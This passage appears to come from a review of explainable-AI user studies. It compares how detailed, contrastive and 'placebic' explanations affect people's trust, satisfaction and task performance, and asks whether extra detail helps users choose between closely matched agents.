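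Median trust on a five-point scale was half a point higher among people who read contrastive explanations than among those who read full ones, for both machines. Trust among people who read no explanation was in between and did not differ significantly from either group's. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less likely than those who read no explanation to believe that the machine had done the right thing.

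Winikoff treats higher trust as a good outcome because both machines behaved sensibly. Higher trust helps someone choose between agents only if it goes to the better one. An explanation that made Blair trust every car more would not help Blair choose one. Nobody in this study compared two agents doing the same job.

*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that people generally preferred more detail, up to a point. The researchers' software explains conclusions such as why a ship is probably fishing illegally or why fog is likely. It can shorten an explanation by removing either repeated facts and trivial logical steps, the general rules that connect the facts, or background knowledge. In the study, 111 people from Mechanical Turk saw pairs of explanations for the same conclusion and rated each one.

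Most people rated the more complex explanation higher, but not when the extra material was repetition and trivial steps. About 65% of the people who saw that comparison said the longer version added no useful information. Many also saw no point in an explanation of a heatwave telling them that 35 °C is hotter than 24 or 25 °C. The connecting rules were more welcome. One of five defence experts who did the same task was glad to learn that "illegal fishing activities" don't have to involve fish.

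Blom and colleagues relate this to an argument by several philosophers that explanations work best at a moderate level of detail. If an explanation is too abstract, the reader can't tell what would have led to a different outcome. If it is too specific, useless details hide the ones that matter. Blair learns little from being told that a car left the highway "to optimise its route", or from a list of every sensor reading at the time. It would be more useful to know that the car left because the next exit was ten kilometres further on.

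The right level also varied with the reader and the scenario, much as participants in the tic-tac-toe study disagreed about which chart was clearest. But Blom and colleagues asked only what people thought of the explanations. They didn't test whether the preferred ones helped people spot a wrong conclusion or choose between two systems.

### Liking an explanation is not the same as learning from it

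Two recent experiments suggest that people often can't tell which details help them, so their preference for detail may not be good evidence that the detail is useful. Both experiments compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but contain nothing the reader can use. For example, a car might display a message that it left the highway because its program selected that action.

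In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people practiced a task with an AI agent's explanations and then took a test. Those who had useful explanations performed better and improved the most between practice and test. Yet the paper describes their satisfaction with the agent as equivalent to that of people who had placebic explanations (p = 0.048). This p-value seems to come from a test in which a low value is evidence that the groups are alike, so the evidence only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold.

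*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found similar results with puzzles. People who received useful explanations earned significantly higher puzzle scores, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the agent explained itself. However, placebic explanations weren't significantly more satisfying than none. This makes it less likely that people were pleased to receive any explanation, and more likely that the questionnaires measured something else. *Beyond Satisfaction* suggests that people's ratings partly reflected how well they had done at the task.

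The same problem appears in studies that asked people to compare agents, which neither of these experiments did. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Huber and colleagues, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps helped people choose the better agent but did not make them significantly more satisfied. When people judged the agents' strategies from random clips, those who saw saliency maps scored half as well at identifying the important objects as those who did not, but were about as satisfied (3.12 and 3.17 out of 5). In the COViz study of highway agents, many participants liked the most helpful combination of explanations the least.

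Satisfaction has some value, since people who dislike an explanation may stop reading it. In the strategy task, participants were also significantly more satisfied with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, which helped them more.

### Why these results don't rule out a benefit for close agents

Most of this evidence does little to refute the view that users need more detailed explanations to compare agents of similar quality. In most of these experiments, people predicted one agent's moves or rated explanations of its decisions, so there was no quality gap to vary. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that most user studies involved simple models and that few tested complex ones, such as reinforcement learning agents, with non-experts.

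The Ms. Pac-Man experiment included three pairs of agents, but Huber and colleagues gave the agents different aims instead of setting the gaps in quality between them, and their main analysis combines the pairs. Combining them could hide a benefit for close agents. If saliency maps had raised the success rate by 30 percentage points for the closest pair and done nothing for the other two, the overall rate would have risen by only 10 points. Judging by the reported margins of error, an experiment of this size would miss a 10-point rise more often than not. For people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point drop to a 15-point gain from the maps.

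In Amir and Amir's Pac-Man study, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had an advantage over HIGHLIGHTS for the closest pair of agents. This is some evidence that detail can help with close agents, but the improvement came from a more varied choice of clips, not from adding information to each decision. (Huber and colleagues name the wrong pair in their summary of this result but the right one in their chart caption.)

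The reply works less well against the follow-up tic-tac-toe experiment, where the agents were closely matched and extra charts still brought no clear benefit.
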